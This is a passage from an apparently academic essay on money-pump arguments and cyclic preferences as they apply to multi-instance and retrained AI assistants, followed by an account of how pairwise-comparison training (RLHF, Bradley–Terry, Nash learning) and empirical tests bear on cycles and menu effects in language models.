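So far, every pump has involved a single agent that faces all the offers. But a company may run many instances of the same assistant, each a separate run of the model that makes one purchase and stops, with no memory of the others. Before the company can stop repeated fees, someone has to notice that they are connected, which is harder if a different instance paid each one. The seller, however, can keep a record of all the purchases.

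### Three instances and one account

Suppose an assistant manages a traveller's flight booking and prefers flight a to b, b to c and c to a. The traveller has a ticket for a. On Monday, the airline offers to change it to c for $5, and one instance of the assistant accepts. On Tuesday, a second instance finds a ticket for c on the account and pays $5 to change it to b. On Wednesday, a third pays $5 to change b to a. None of them knows about the other two.

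Each instance got a flight it preferred, at a price it was willing to pay. The traveller has the original ticket and $15 less.

In the everyday sense, the airline exploited the traveller, who paid $15 for nothing. But the instances made all the choices, and the traveller may have consistent preferences or not care which flight it is. The instances spent the traveller's money, and none of them paid for a flight it could have kept for free. Wednesday's instance paid for flight a, but had not held it before.

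No instance broke the rule against knowingly paying for what one could have kept, because none of them knew about the later offers. A single assistant that handled all three days without knowing about them would not have broken it either. The rule also applies only if a plan to refuse every offer is available to the agent. Gustafsson counts a plan as available only if the agent can follow it intentionally, which includes intending, at each later step, to carry out the rest. An instance that stops after one trade has no later steps at which to intend this, so the plan is not available to it.

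It is less clear that the instances were rational. All three are runs of the same model, so each presumably had all three preferences, though it acted on only one. Monday's instance would have made Tuesday's trade if it had been running that day. In Gustafsson's view, an agent with irrational preferences violates a requirement of rationality at every moment it has them, whether or not it is trading. If he is right, all three instances had irrational preferences, though none made an irrational choice. If each instance had only the preference it acted on, his argument would not count against any of them.

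### The parts of persistence

A person usually carries belongings, memories, preferences and long-term interests from one day to the next. A software agent can keep some of these without the others, and the money-pump argument depends on them in different ways.

| What carries over | Its role in the argument | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| holdings | the agent keeps what it has until it trades it | the possibility of the pump |
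| memory of earlier offers | none | no premise, but the agent loses a way to defend itself |
| preferences | one set of preferences explains every choice | the step from the loss to irrational preferences |
| concern for the final outcome | the agent compares the endings that its choices lead to | backward induction |

Suppose the three instances work for three different travellers, who start with tickets for a, c and b. The airline makes the same three changes and collects the same $15, but no traveller pays to end up with their original ticket. Because the travellers don't share holdings, the trades are three ordinary purchases, and each traveller gets a flight that the assistant preferred to the original one.

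Gustafsson's money pumps assume that preferences do not change between trades. If they can change, each choice may come from a different, consistent ranking, and the agent's loss no longer shows that its preferences are cyclic.

The instance must care about the final outcome because backward induction works by comparing final outcomes. An instance that cares only about which flight is on the account when its own session ends has no reason to consider what happens afterwards, even if it can predict it exactly. The instance must also care about the traveller's money, because the argument assumes that an agent will give up at least a little of something it values to get an option it prefers. The instance may not value $5 from someone else's account.

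### Requirements that apply only to a moment

Some philosophers think that, for purposes of rationality, even a person's past and future selves should count much like other people. Brian Hedden defends this view in *Time-Slice Rationality*, and Sarah Moss has defended a similar one. A time-slice is a person as they are at one moment. Lenman's *Reasons without Humans*, a critical review of Hedden's later book, quotes the book's first claim: "All requirements of rationality are synchronic." So what you ought to think or prefer now does not depend directly on what you thought or preferred at other times. The book's second claim is that your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times should play the same role in your reasoning as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

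One of Hedden's examples is a physicist called Frank, who accepts four different interpretations of quantum mechanics in one day without learning anything new. Frank seems irrational, whereas physicists at a conference can disagree about the same question and all be reasonable. Hedden's explanation is that the physicists have different evidence, rather than the more obvious one that Frank has to agree with himself but the physicists don't have to agree with one another. On Hedden's view, a given body of evidence supports only one set of beliefs, so the physicists would also have to agree if they all had the same evidence, as Frank does all day.

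Hedden supports the view with puzzles about identity. In one, a machine scans a traveller in New York, destroys her body and builds one exact duplicate in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the original traveller. But if the one in Los Angeles learns something new, we can work out from her evidence what she ought to believe, without settling who she is. Instances of an AI assistant are an everyday version of this case.

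The argument about evidence does not carry over easily to preferences. Two people with the same information can reasonably prefer different flights, and the article on time-slice rationality discusses only belief. So even if two instances with the same evidence must agree about when a flight lands, they may not have to agree about which flight is better.

*Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that there is at least one requirement across time, which is to fill in the details of a plan you have left incomplete. An instance that inherits a half-finished itinerary might have such a duty, but Wednesday's instance in the flight example had no plan to complete.

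### Sequences that end badly

Hedden applied the same approach to money pumps in a chapter of a thesis, *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (Hedden, 2012). The chapter shares its title with a journal article, *Options and Diachronic Tragedy* (Hedden, 2015). A sequence of choices is "tragic" if, at every point, the agent prefers another sequence it could have followed. Hedden's example with cyclic preferences is a version of Dougherty's pump that involves an apple, a blueberry and a cherry pie, and three swaps costing 10 cents each. The agent wants to make each swap whether or not it makes the others, and ends up with the same pies and 30 cents less.

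Hedden reconstructs the case against such preferences in two steps. First, preferences are irrational if, in some situation, whatever the agent does will include something it should not do given those preferences. Second, the pie owner seems to be in such a situation, because refusing any one offer would be a mistake and so would accepting all three.

Hedden rejects the second step because it treats the whole sequence as something the agent can do rightly or wrongly. On his account, an agent's options at a given time are only the decisions it can make then. Suppose a hiker could wade across a swollen creek but seriously doubts that she can. She is not irrational if she looks for another crossing, so Hedden concludes that an option must be something the agent both can do and believes to be fully under its control. A series of trades over three days is not an option in this sense, because the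 agent's later selves would have to cooperate. On this view, if each decision was reasonable when the agent made it, the agent can't be criticised for the sequence as a whole.

This fits the flight example well, because Monday's instance could not decide what Wednesday's would do. But Hedden's view does not excuse every decision that leads to a bad sequence. If an agent knows it can settle its later choices in advance, failing to do so can be irrational. Suppose Monday's instance knew about all three offers and could lock the booking after its own change. If it left the booking unlocked, Hedden could criticise that decision without judging the sequence as a whole.

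Hedden compares these cases to the prisoner's dilemma. Each prisoner does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. People don't usually conclude that either prisoner, or the pair, is irrational. One difference is that prisoners may not care about each other, while your present self presumably cares about your future self. Hedden replies that any such concern should already be part of your present preferences. Two selves can also want the same thing and still lose because they disagree about how to get it.

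The comparison with the prisoner's dilemma suits changes of mind better than it suits cycles. Each prisoner has consistent preferences, and the trouble comes from the difference between them. When an agent's cyclic preferences stay the same, its selves on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday each have the whole cycle, so the conflict exists even if only one of them ever makes a choice.

Hedden also thinks that cyclic preferences are irrational, but his argument doesn't involve trades. Reasons support preferring a to b only if there is more reason to want a than to want b. "More" is transitive, so there cannot be more reason to want a than b, more to want b than c, and more to want c than a. At least one preference in a cycle must therefore lack support, and we can see this from the cycle alone. An opponent could answer that the reasons depend on which options are being compared, as they do for the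 arbitrator who rejects a division only when a better one for everybody is available. Levy raised the same dispute about pairs and larger menus.

Gustafsson and Hedden agree that cyclic preferences are irrational because of what the agent prefers at a single moment. Gustafsson denies that a sequence of choices can be irrational if the agent's choices, beliefs and preferences are all rational at each moment. He argues that a rule against the sequence could not guide anyone, because nobody can make a choice outside time. But he assumes that knowingly following a losing plan violates some requirement, so if none of the choices is at fault, the preferences must be. Hedden rejects that assumption, so he does not think the loss shows that anything was irrational.

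### Instances that predict one another

Treating the three instances as separate agents does not by itself protect them from the upfront pump. The traveller again has a ticket for flight a, and the airline will make up to three offers, stopping when an instance accepts one.

1. On Monday, pay $5 and hear nothing more.
2. On Tuesday, change to b for free.
3. On Wednesday, change to c for free.

This time each instance knows every offer and the other instances' preferences, and cares only about the traveller's final flight and what it costs. Wednesday's instance would take c instead of a. Tuesday's instance can predict this, so it would take b. Monday's instance can predict that too, so if it prefers a to b even at $5 more, it pays $5 to keep a, which the traveller could have kept for free if all three instances had refused their offers.

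The backward induction is the same as for a single agent. Only Monday's instance acts, because its payment ends the series. It predicts what Tuesday's and Wednesday's instances would choose, and its predictions would be the same whether it regarded them as itself or as colleagues.

One premise does look weaker, because Monday's instance could have kept flight a for free only if two other instances had refused changes they wanted, and it controlled neither. A single agent can make a similar excuse about its later self. Gustafsson answers that the agent can't rely on that self because its own preferences are cyclic. This answer still works if the instances are copies, since Monday's instance can't rely on Wednesday's because of a preference they share, for c over a.

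The answer fails if the later instances have different preferences. Suppose Monday's instance ranks a above b and b above c, but knows that a different model will take over the booking on Tuesday and choose b. Monday's instance would still pay the $5. Its preferences are consistent, and paying is its best option given the other model's preferences. The result depends on whether the instances have the same preferences, which copies of one model may have without being the same agent.

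Shared aims and accurate predictions also protect the account from the first series of trades, just as foresight protects an agent from the standard money pump. Tuesday's instance would keep c, and the traveller would have paid $5 for one change that the assistant wanted.

Suppose three instances receive Hedden's three offers about the pies at the same moment. Even if each knows what the other two will do, each still prefers to accept. We could ask whether they are one inconsistent agent or three agents. In *Rationality and Synchronic Identity*, Hedden raises a similar question about contradictory beliefs, which are irrational in one mind but not when two people hold one each. Hedden answers that there are vastly more agents than we might have thought. On that view, we can presumably count both each instance and the group as agents.

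Backward induction fails if an instance cares only about its own step. In the upfront pump, Monday's instance would refuse to pay for a flight that is already on the account. Tuesday's would keep a instead of taking b, Wednesday's would take c, and the traveller would pay nothing. The same happens if each instance cares about the final outcome but does not know that more offers are coming. These are the instances that lose $15 in the first series of trades. The two pumps work on different kinds of assistant, so an airline would need to know which kind it was dealing with.

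Gustafsson's argument is harder to escape by pointing out that an instance will never face more than one offer. It requires only that an agent with those preferences could face the whole series, and a developer could easily put all three offers into one session. The argument fails only if the preferences themselves make the series impossible. For example, an assistant might prefer c to a only for bookings that one instance handles from start to finish, and have its other two preferences only for bookings that several instances share. No single series of offers could then bring out all three preferences. Gustafsson would ask whether it is rational to care how many instances handle a booking. If it is not, he would treat the two kinds of booking as the same, and the series would become possible again.

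### Memory as a premise and as a defence

A common objection, often made online, is that money-pump arguments assume agents without memories. According to this objection, an agent that could remember would look at all the offers, choose an ending in which it does not pay for nothing, and stick to the plan. The objection is aimed at the premise that a choice should depend only on what the agent can still reach, which requires the agent to choose as if it had forgotten earlier offers.

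An agent can satisfy the premise and still remember every offer, as long as it treats the ones it has turned down as no longer relevant. But the objection is right that, under the premise, memory has very little effect on what the agent chooses. Two agents that know the same things about their remaining options should choose alike, even if only one of them remembers how it got there.

That is a demanding idealisation for people, but it may accurately describe an assistant whose instances start afresh. Wednesday's instance can't stick to Monday's plan if it has no record of it. This makes the argument more realistic for some AI agents than for people.

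Forgetting also removes the practical defences that need a record of earlier offers, though the record can be kept outside the agent. If Wednesday's instance reads the account history, it will see that the traveller had flight a on Monday and has paid $10 since. It then has to act on that information, which with cyclic preferences can mean refusing a flight it prefers.

The hotel that adds and removes room c also benefits when the booking program keeps no record of its earlier choices. If a different instance makes each switch, no instance sees both lists, so none can tell that the program's preference has reversed.

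A forgetful agent can sometimes work out what it has forgotten. *How to lose your memory without losing your money* (Bradley 2024) discusses a puzzle about bets that David Christensen raised in 1991. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that tomorrow will be cloudy is willing to pay £5 for a ticket that returns £10 if it isn't. Someone who thinks the chance is 90% is willing to pay £9 for a ticket that returns £11 if it is. If both buy their tickets, together they lose £3 if it is cloudy and £4 if it isn't. One person loses the same amounts if they buy the £9 ticket when they are 90% confident and the £5 ticket after forgetting lowers their confidence to 50%.

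Bradley argues that this person can avoid the loss if they know the whole scheme each time they bet. When a bookmaker offers the second ticket, they can infer that they must have been more confident of cloud when they bought the first. Since they knew more then, they should trust that earlier opinion at least partly and turn the ticket down. A bookmaker who has forgotten as much as the person has won't know which ticket to offer.

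This reasoning is less helpful to an assistant with cyclic preferences. If Wednesday's instance knows that accepting the $5 offer would return the traveller to the original flight, it can infer that the original was flight a. But Monday's instance knew nothing more about which flight was better, so Wednesday's instance has no reason to trust Monday's judgement over its own. The airline's database also keeps a record of the earlier bookings.

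### Retraining between trades

Suppose the developer releases a new version of the assistant each night. Each version has one consistent ranking of the flights, and its preferences are strong enough to justify paying $5 for a flight it ranks higher.

| Day | Ranking, best first | Trade for $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | c, a, b | a for c |
| Tuesday | b, c, a | c for b |
| Wednesday | a, b, c | b for a |

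The traveller has lost $15, as before, but no version of the traveller ever had cyclic preferences. The traveller's rankings on the three days match those of the three voters whose majority preferences formed a cycle. Davidson and colleagues left open the possibility that Mr. S. also had no cyclic preferences at any one time.

Agents can also lose in this way when they foresee everything that will happen. Hedden retells Derek Parfit's story of a Russian nobleman, a fervent leftist of 20 who knows that he will be a fervent rightist by middle age. He will inherit $100,000 at 60. He can sign a contract now that will give $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at 60 he can give $50,000 to right-wing ones. At 20 he prefers to sign whatever he will do later, and at 60 he prefers to give to the right whether or not he signed. So he makes both gifts, which cancel out, and at both ages he would rather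 have made neither.

Hedden uses the story to show that a foreseeable loss need not come from irrational preferences. The example does not count against Gustafsson's argument, because he considers only agents whose preferences stay the same. That restriction also limits how far his argument applies to a product that its developer keeps retraining. His reply to agents that change their preferences to escape a pump does not apply to the assistant in the table, because the developer changed the assistant's preferences and those changes caused the loss.

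Bradley describes a similar problem with beliefs. Someone who undergoes a conversion may draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and neither the earlier nor the later self regards the other as better informed. Each will then bet against the other, so the person can lose money overall, even when both selves know the whole betting scheme. Bradley argues that this lack of deference is necessary for such a loss, but not sufficient. Retraining could create the same problem between two versions of an assistant if both have the same facts about a purchase and neither treats the other's judgement as better.

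Retraining can also prevent a loss. If Tuesday's version had preferred c to b, it would have refused the second change, and the traveller would have kept flight c for a total of $5. The account loses $15 only if the preferences change in an order that benefits the airline.

We can't tell from the bank statement alone whether a cycle or retraining caused the loss, but we can rule out a single transitive ranking behind all three trades, assuming cheaper is better. The assistant paid $5 to swap flight a for c on Monday, $5 to swap c for b on Tuesday, and $5 to swap b for a on Wednesday. A transitive ranking that explained all three trades would have to put paying $5 for flight a above having it for free. So either the assistant's preferences form a cycle, or something changed from day to day, such as its training, its information or the element of chance in its choices.

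A developer can test one saved version by giving it all three pairs several times under the same conditions. If that version's choices reliably form a cycle, Gustafsson's argument applies to it, however briefly each instance runs. If every version is consistent, making each one more coherent would not have saved the traveller any money. The developer would instead need to keep the preferences stable between releases, or have each new version check the account's history before it pays to reverse an earlier purchase.

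## What training on pairwise comparisons does to cycles and menu effects

Developers usually train an AI assistant partly on judgements about which of two answers is better. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer starts with a language model that has learned to predict text. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, describe three further steps:

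1. Raters, who may be people or other language models, see a prompt with two possible answers and pick the one they prefer.
2. The developer fits a reward model to these choices. This is usually another language model, adapted to output a single number that scores an answer to a given prompt.
3. The developer trains the assistant to produce answers with high scores. The result is a policy, the rule by which the assistant turns a prompt into an answer.

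Cycles and menu effects can remain in an assistant's choices after training on pairwise comparisons. The reward model gives each answer to a prompt a numerical score, so its ranking of the answers to that prompt cannot contain a cycle. But when an assistant chooses from a list, the list is part of the prompt, and the same option can score differently when the list changes. Training can therefore remove a cycle among the answers to one prompt and leave the same cycle in place across several prompts.

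### One score per answer

Developers commonly fit the reward model with the Bradley–Terry model. If r(x, a) is the score of answer a to prompt x, then

P(a preferred to b, given x) = e^r(x, a) / (e^r(x, a) + e^r(x, b)).

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. The developer looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

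These scores rule out cycles among responses to the same prompt. If a scores higher than b and b scores higher than c, then a scores higher than c, so the model must also predict that raters will usually prefer a to c.

The formula covers only pairs of answers. It is usually extended to more answers with Luce's formula, which reduces to it when there are two options. The extended model therefore satisfies Luce's ratio condition.

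Pairwise comparisons can't show whether this extension is correct. Xu and colleagues imagine a language model that guesses people's favourite pet, where half the people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. The possible answers are "dog", "cat" and "feline", and cat lovers choose at random between the last two. Every pairwise comparison comes out at 50%, so all three answers get the same score, and Luce's formula predicts that each will win a third of the time when all three are available. But "dog" would still win half the time, because adding a synonym for "cat" doesn't change how many people prefer dogs.

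Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) showed in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* that the problem is general. They studied a standard model in which someone who likes one option may be especially likely to like another. They proved that infinitely many patterns of such correlations fit the same pairwise choices, but that choices of the best of three are enough to tell the patterns apart. A developer who collects only pairwise comparisons is therefore assuming Luce's condition, and the pets example shows that a sensible population can violate it.

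### Three raters whose majority preferences cycle

Suppose the committee from the first section supplies the training data. Its three members rank three answers to a prompt as abc, bca and cab, so a majority prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, each by two to one.

If each pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting scores are those that correctly predict each answer's total wins. Answer a wins two thirds of its comparisons with b and one third of those with c, which is half overall. Answers b and c also win half of their comparisons. Equal scores predict exactly these totals, so the fitted scores are equal. This also follows from symmetry, since replacing a with b, b with c, and c with a leaves the data unchanged.

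The fitted model predicts 50% for every pair, although the raters chose one side 67% of the time. It would have learned the same scores from raters who tossed coins, so nobody can tell from the reward that the raters' choices formed a cycle or followed any pattern.

In practice, small chance differences among raters break such ties. Suppose that in a large group of raters, 34% rank the answers abc, 33% bca and 33% cab. Answer a then scores slightly higher than the others, so a policy that pursues only reward gives answer a every time. If the extra 1% ranked the answers bca instead, the policy would always give answer b. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar example to argue that optimising a reward makes an assistant too sensitive to the exact mix of raters.

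Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. They asked it for its favourite colour and trained it on 2,048 artificial comparisons from three simulated people whose majority preferences between red, green and blue formed a cycle. After training, the model answered "green" every time, although nothing in the underlying preferences favoured green.

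### When a reward model can match its raters

A different scoring formula would not have preserved the cycle. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) asked when each answer can have a single score such that the answer the majority prefers in every pair has the higher score. They proved that, if no pair is tied, such scores exist if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle.

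The scores can't exist if there is a cycle, because each answer in it would need a higher score than the next, all the way round to the first. If there are no cycles and no ties, the majority preferences rank the answers from best to worst, and the developer can assign scores in that order. Liu and colleagues also showed that in any longer cycle, some three of the answers form a cycle themselves, so checking triples is enough.

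They then simulated how often cycles occur with three answers. About 6% of randomly chosen mixes of the six possible rankings produced a cycle. With at least three raters, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. This holds if each rater independently draws a ranking at random. Better answers can tend to rank higher, as long as no answer's advantage grows without limit.

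Liu and colleagues correctly conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences, but the result about random rankings is weaker evidence of a practical problem than it seems. One cycle among thousands of answers may affect very few comparisons. In their model where some answers are better than others, a large enough population would choose between any two answers exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. The cycles arise because a fixed number of raters judge many answers of similar quality. To that extent they are sampling noise, which a reward model ought to smooth out. Losing cycles that come from lasting disagreements between groups of people, like the one among the three raters, is more serious.

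### The answers that raters compare

Bradley–Terry scores may not match the majority's preferences even when some set of scores would. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example with five people. Two of them rank the colours red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three to two, so there is no cycle, and scores that matched the majority would put blue first. But red beats green by five to zero, which gives red seven wins in total, blue six and green two. When all pairs are equally common, the fitted scores follow total wins, so red gets the highest score.

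If green is left out, blue beats red three to two and gets the higher score. The experiments with Gemma confirmed both predictions. The model answered "blue" when it was trained on red and blue alone, and almost always answered "red" when the training data included green.

This looks like Morgenbesser's switch from apple to blueberry, but here the set of answers in the training data changes. Each finished reward model gives every colour one score, so picking the highest-scoring colour satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) for one chooser. But Arrow's condition, which concerns how individual rankings combine into a group ranking, fails. Whoever assembles the comparisons can therefore change the assistant's answer without changing any rater's opinion. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes guarding against one version of this by requiring that adding duplicates of existing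 answers leave the reward function unchanged.

Duplicates cause much more trouble when raters choose from larger sets. Xu and colleagues trained reward models on answers to the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 wrote short answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the raters, and chose its own answers about 70% of the time. When each training comparison contained one answer from each model, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. When each contained one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, the reward model's accuracy fell below 50%, and it gave GPT-3.5's answers the higher scores.

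Luce's condition explains the reversal. If three similar answers from GPT-4 split 70% of the choices equally, each wins about 23%, while the single answer from GPT-3.5 wins 30%. A model based on the condition then predicts that GPT-3.5's answer would also win a direct comparison with any one of the GPT-4 answers.

Some methods have a related problem even when answers are compared only in pairs. In inclusive learning, for example, the policy's probability of giving an answer is also that answer's score. Suppose 60% of people prefer one message, which has 10 possible wordings, and 40% prefer another, which has 100. To match the pairwise choices, each wording of the first message must be 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the second. The first message then gets only 15/(15 + 100), or 13%, of the total probability, although most people prefer it.

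### From a consistent reward to a policy

In the last step of RLHF, the developer usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which is the language model as it was before this step. The penalty is β times a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Apart from how they scale β, Xu and colleagues give the solution as

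policy(y | x) = reference(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, uses the same formula. Real training only approximates this solution, but the solution already shows how an inconsistent policy can come from a consistent reward.

If the hotel-booking program's reward for each room does not depend on the list, then after training, the odds of choosing a over b are the reference model's odds multiplied by e^((r(a) − r(b))/β). For example, the reference model might choose a and b equally often when the list contains only those two, but choose b five times as often as a when the list also contains c. The reward for a might be one point higher than the reward for b.

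| | Odds of a over b from {a, b} | Odds of a over b from {a, b, c} |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1 | 0.2 |
| β = 1 | 2.7 | 0.54 |
| β = 0.5 | 7.4 | 1.5 |
| β = 0.25 | 54.6 | 10.9 |

When β is 1, the program still favours a on the short list and b on the long one. A weaker penalty makes a the favourite on both lists. But the odds in the first column are always five times those in the second, because the reward multiplies both by the same factor. Training can make the program book a almost every time from either list, but it never restores Luce's condition.

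Cycles behave in the same way. The reward's advantages for a over b, b over c and c over a add up to zero, so they cannot cancel a cycle in the reference model's odds. They can only reverse one or more of the three choices, if they are large enough.

The reward may also depend on the list. The Bradley–Terry fit uses only differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to one prompt doesn't change its predictions. Comparing "book a" with "book b" when the prompt lists two rooms therefore doesn't constrain their scores when the prompt lists three. If raters prefer a from the short list and b from the long one, the reward model can match both preferences perfectly.

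Suppose the three raters see three separate prompts instead of comparing three answers to one prompt. The first prompt lists rooms a and b, the second b and c, and the third c and a. Each prompt has its own two scores, so the reward model can score room a 0.69 higher than b on the first, b 0.69 higher than c on the second, and c 0.69 higher than a on the third. These gaps reproduce the two-to-one majorities exactly. The scores are consistent within each prompt, but if the penalty is weak, the trained program almost always books room a from the first list, b from the second and c from the third.

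A real reward model uses the same neural network for every prompt, so it may learn what makes a room good in general and apply that to every list. This would reduce cycles and menu effects, but the model could fit the comparisons without learning anything so general.

A developer can instead guarantee consistency by design. If software gives the reward model one room at a time, without the list, and books the room with the highest score, its choices follow a fixed ranking and satisfy IIA. But the software then can't take the list into account even when there is a good reason to, so it could not copy the employee who avoids putting a client in the cheapest room available.

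### Choosing with a single token

Language models produce text in small units called tokens. Before producing each one, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit, and the softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities. If the options are labeled A, B and C, the model can choose by producing one of those letters. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) proves that this procedure is exactly a conditional logit model, which economists have used since the 1970s to study how people choose.

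In a conditional logit model, an agent gives each option a value, adds random noise drawn separately for each option, and takes the option with the highest total. In symbols, for a token i,

U(i) = u(i) + τ × noise(i),

where u(i) is the logit and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. If the noise has a particular bell-like shape called the Gumbel distribution, the chance that i has the highest total is e^(u(i)/τ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. That is the softmax formula. Economists studying people have to infer the values from choices, but a researcher with access to a language model's internal numbers can read the logits directly.

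Luce's condition therefore holds automatically within a fixed prompt. Suppose the logits for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and the temperature is 1. The model is 2.7 times as likely to choose A as B. If the developer's software blocks the letter C, the ratio stays at 2.7.

When room C is deleted from the prompt, the model processes a new text and recalculates every logit. The softmax formula doesn't guarantee that the difference between the logits for A and B stays the same. Buchanan and Foster therefore tested whether IIA holds across prompts, and found that the models sometimes violate it. Transitivity can also fail across prompts, because although the logits for any one prompt always form a ranking, the rankings from three separate pairwise prompts can form a cycle.

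Buchanan and Foster studied models that answer at once with a single token. Many AI agents write out their reasoning first, and then Luce's condition can fail even within one prompt. In the pets example, a model's reasoning might lead it to "dog" half the time and to an even choice between "cat" and "feline" the other half. "Dog" is then twice as likely as "cat". If software blocks the answer "feline", "cat" gains all of its share and becomes as likely as "dog". Each line of reasoning ends in a softmax choice, but the average over several need not satisfy Luce's condition. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) similarly explain many cycles in models' choices as the result of mixing several consistent rankings.

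### Methods that keep the cycle

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a general preference model that gives each answer a list of coordinates instead of a single score, which lets it represent cycles. With two coordinates, we can picture each answer as an arrow. Roughly, the model predicts that one answer will be preferred to another if the second arrow lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from the first. The strength of the preference depends on the angle between the arrows and on their lengths.

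Three arrows of equal length, spaced a third of a turn apart, form a cycle. With a length of about 0.9, they reproduce the two-to-one majorities of the three raters. If every arrow has the same second coordinate, they all lie within half a turn, so no cycle is possible, and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

Zhang and colleagues built four sets of cyclic comparisons from criteria such as honesty and helpfulness, and trained both kinds of model on them. The general preference model predicted 100% of the test choices correctly on all four sets, while the Bradley–Terry models predicted between 50% and 63%. A single ranking can match at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle, or 67%, so the Bradley–Terry models were close to their limit on three of the sets.

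On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, the advantage was smaller with the larger underlying language model. The average score rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with a model of two billion parameters, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with one of eight billion. This suggests that cycles are not a large part of what ordinary reward models get wrong, at least on that test.

A model of cyclic preferences gives no best answer, so the developer also needs a new training goal. Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which treats training as a game in which two policies answer the same prompt. A preference model estimates the probability that a rater would prefer one answer to the other. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends the approach to diffusion models,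 which many image generators use.

With the three raters, the equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time. Always giving answer a is not an equilibrium, because a policy that always gives c beats it two thirds of the time. Against a policy that always gives a, the equal mixture draws when it gives a, wins a third of the time when it gives b, and wins two thirds of the time when it gives c. Counting a draw as half a win, that averages to half. If the raters are split 34%, 33% and 33% as before, the equilibrium shifts only slightly, to 34% a, 32% b and 34% c. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma on the cycle of colours with a method of this kind, it gave each colour about a third of the time.

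A cycle does not always lead to a mixture. Liu and colleagues proved that, without ties, the equilibrium is a single answer exactly when that answer beats every other by a majority. Cycles among the remaining answers then make no difference. In the example with five people, the method answered "blue" whether or not green was in the training data.

The equilibrium can also be hard to reach, because in a game like rock-paper-scissors the policies may keep circling around it. Zhang and colleagues prove a guarantee for the average of all the policies their method produces during training, but developers normally release only the last one. Munos and colleagues designed an algorithm whose latest policy approaches the equilibrium of a modified game, which penalises moving away from the reference policy. In a test on summarising text, another language model chose the summaries from their best version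 over those from RLHF about 60% of the time, though they warn that the comparison was not designed to show that either method is better.

Nash learning differs from RLHF mainly when all three options are available together. Suppose the three raters judge the program's bookings for every possible list of rooms, each rater's ranking stays fixed, and the penalty for deviating from the reference policy is very weak.

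| Rooms in the prompt | RLHF | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | a | a |
| b, c | b | b |
| c, a | c | c |
| a, b, c | the reference policy's mix, or one arbitrary room if noise breaks the tie | each room a third of the time |

Both methods produce a program with cyclic pairwise choices, although none of the three raters has cyclic preferences. The cycle arises because the program follows the majority on each pair, as a committee would if it voted on two rooms at a time.

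## Cycles and menu effects measured in language models

Training on pairwise comparisons can leave cycles and menu effects in an AI system's choices, but only experiments can show how common they are. Researchers test for cycles by asking a language model to choose from every pair in a set of options. They test for menu effects by adding a third option to a pair and checking whether the model's choice between the original two reverses or only the odds of choosing one over the other shift.

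### How often choices form a cycle

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found very few cycles in large models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak, receiving $500,000 or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They then asked 23 language models which of two events they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question with the events in both orders and usually repeated it ten times.

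They then took random sets of three events and checked whether the model's choices among them formed a cycle. A model that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of these sets. The actual rate fell sharply as models became more capable, and was below 1% for the largest ones.

A low rate can still leave many cycles. There are about 20.7 million ways to pick three events out of 500, so a rate of 0.1% would mean more than 20,000 cycles. Many of the comparisons, such as $500,000 against $10, were also easy because the events differed so much in importance. A model is much more likely to cycle among options that it values about equally.

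When a model had no clear preference, it often gave the same letter in whichever order the options appeared. GPT-4o, for example, answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, whichever came first. It consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000, and the car when the amount was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the constant "A" as how the model expresses indifference when it has to choose. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50% preference, which made the models' other choices easier to predict. That supports their interpretation, though an agent with this habit would still buy whichever of two similar products came first.

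The models in this experiment are now old. They included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, and they answered without writing out any reasoning.

### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

If a model chooses partly by chance, a cycle in one set of answers may be a coincidence. Researchers therefore ask each question many times and compare the probabilities. Let p(a, b) be the probability that the model picks a when the options are a and b, and suppose that p(a, b) and p(b, c) are both at least 50%.

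- Weak stochastic transitivity requires p(a, c) to be at least 50%.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires p(a, c) to be at least as high as both p(a, b) and p(b, c).

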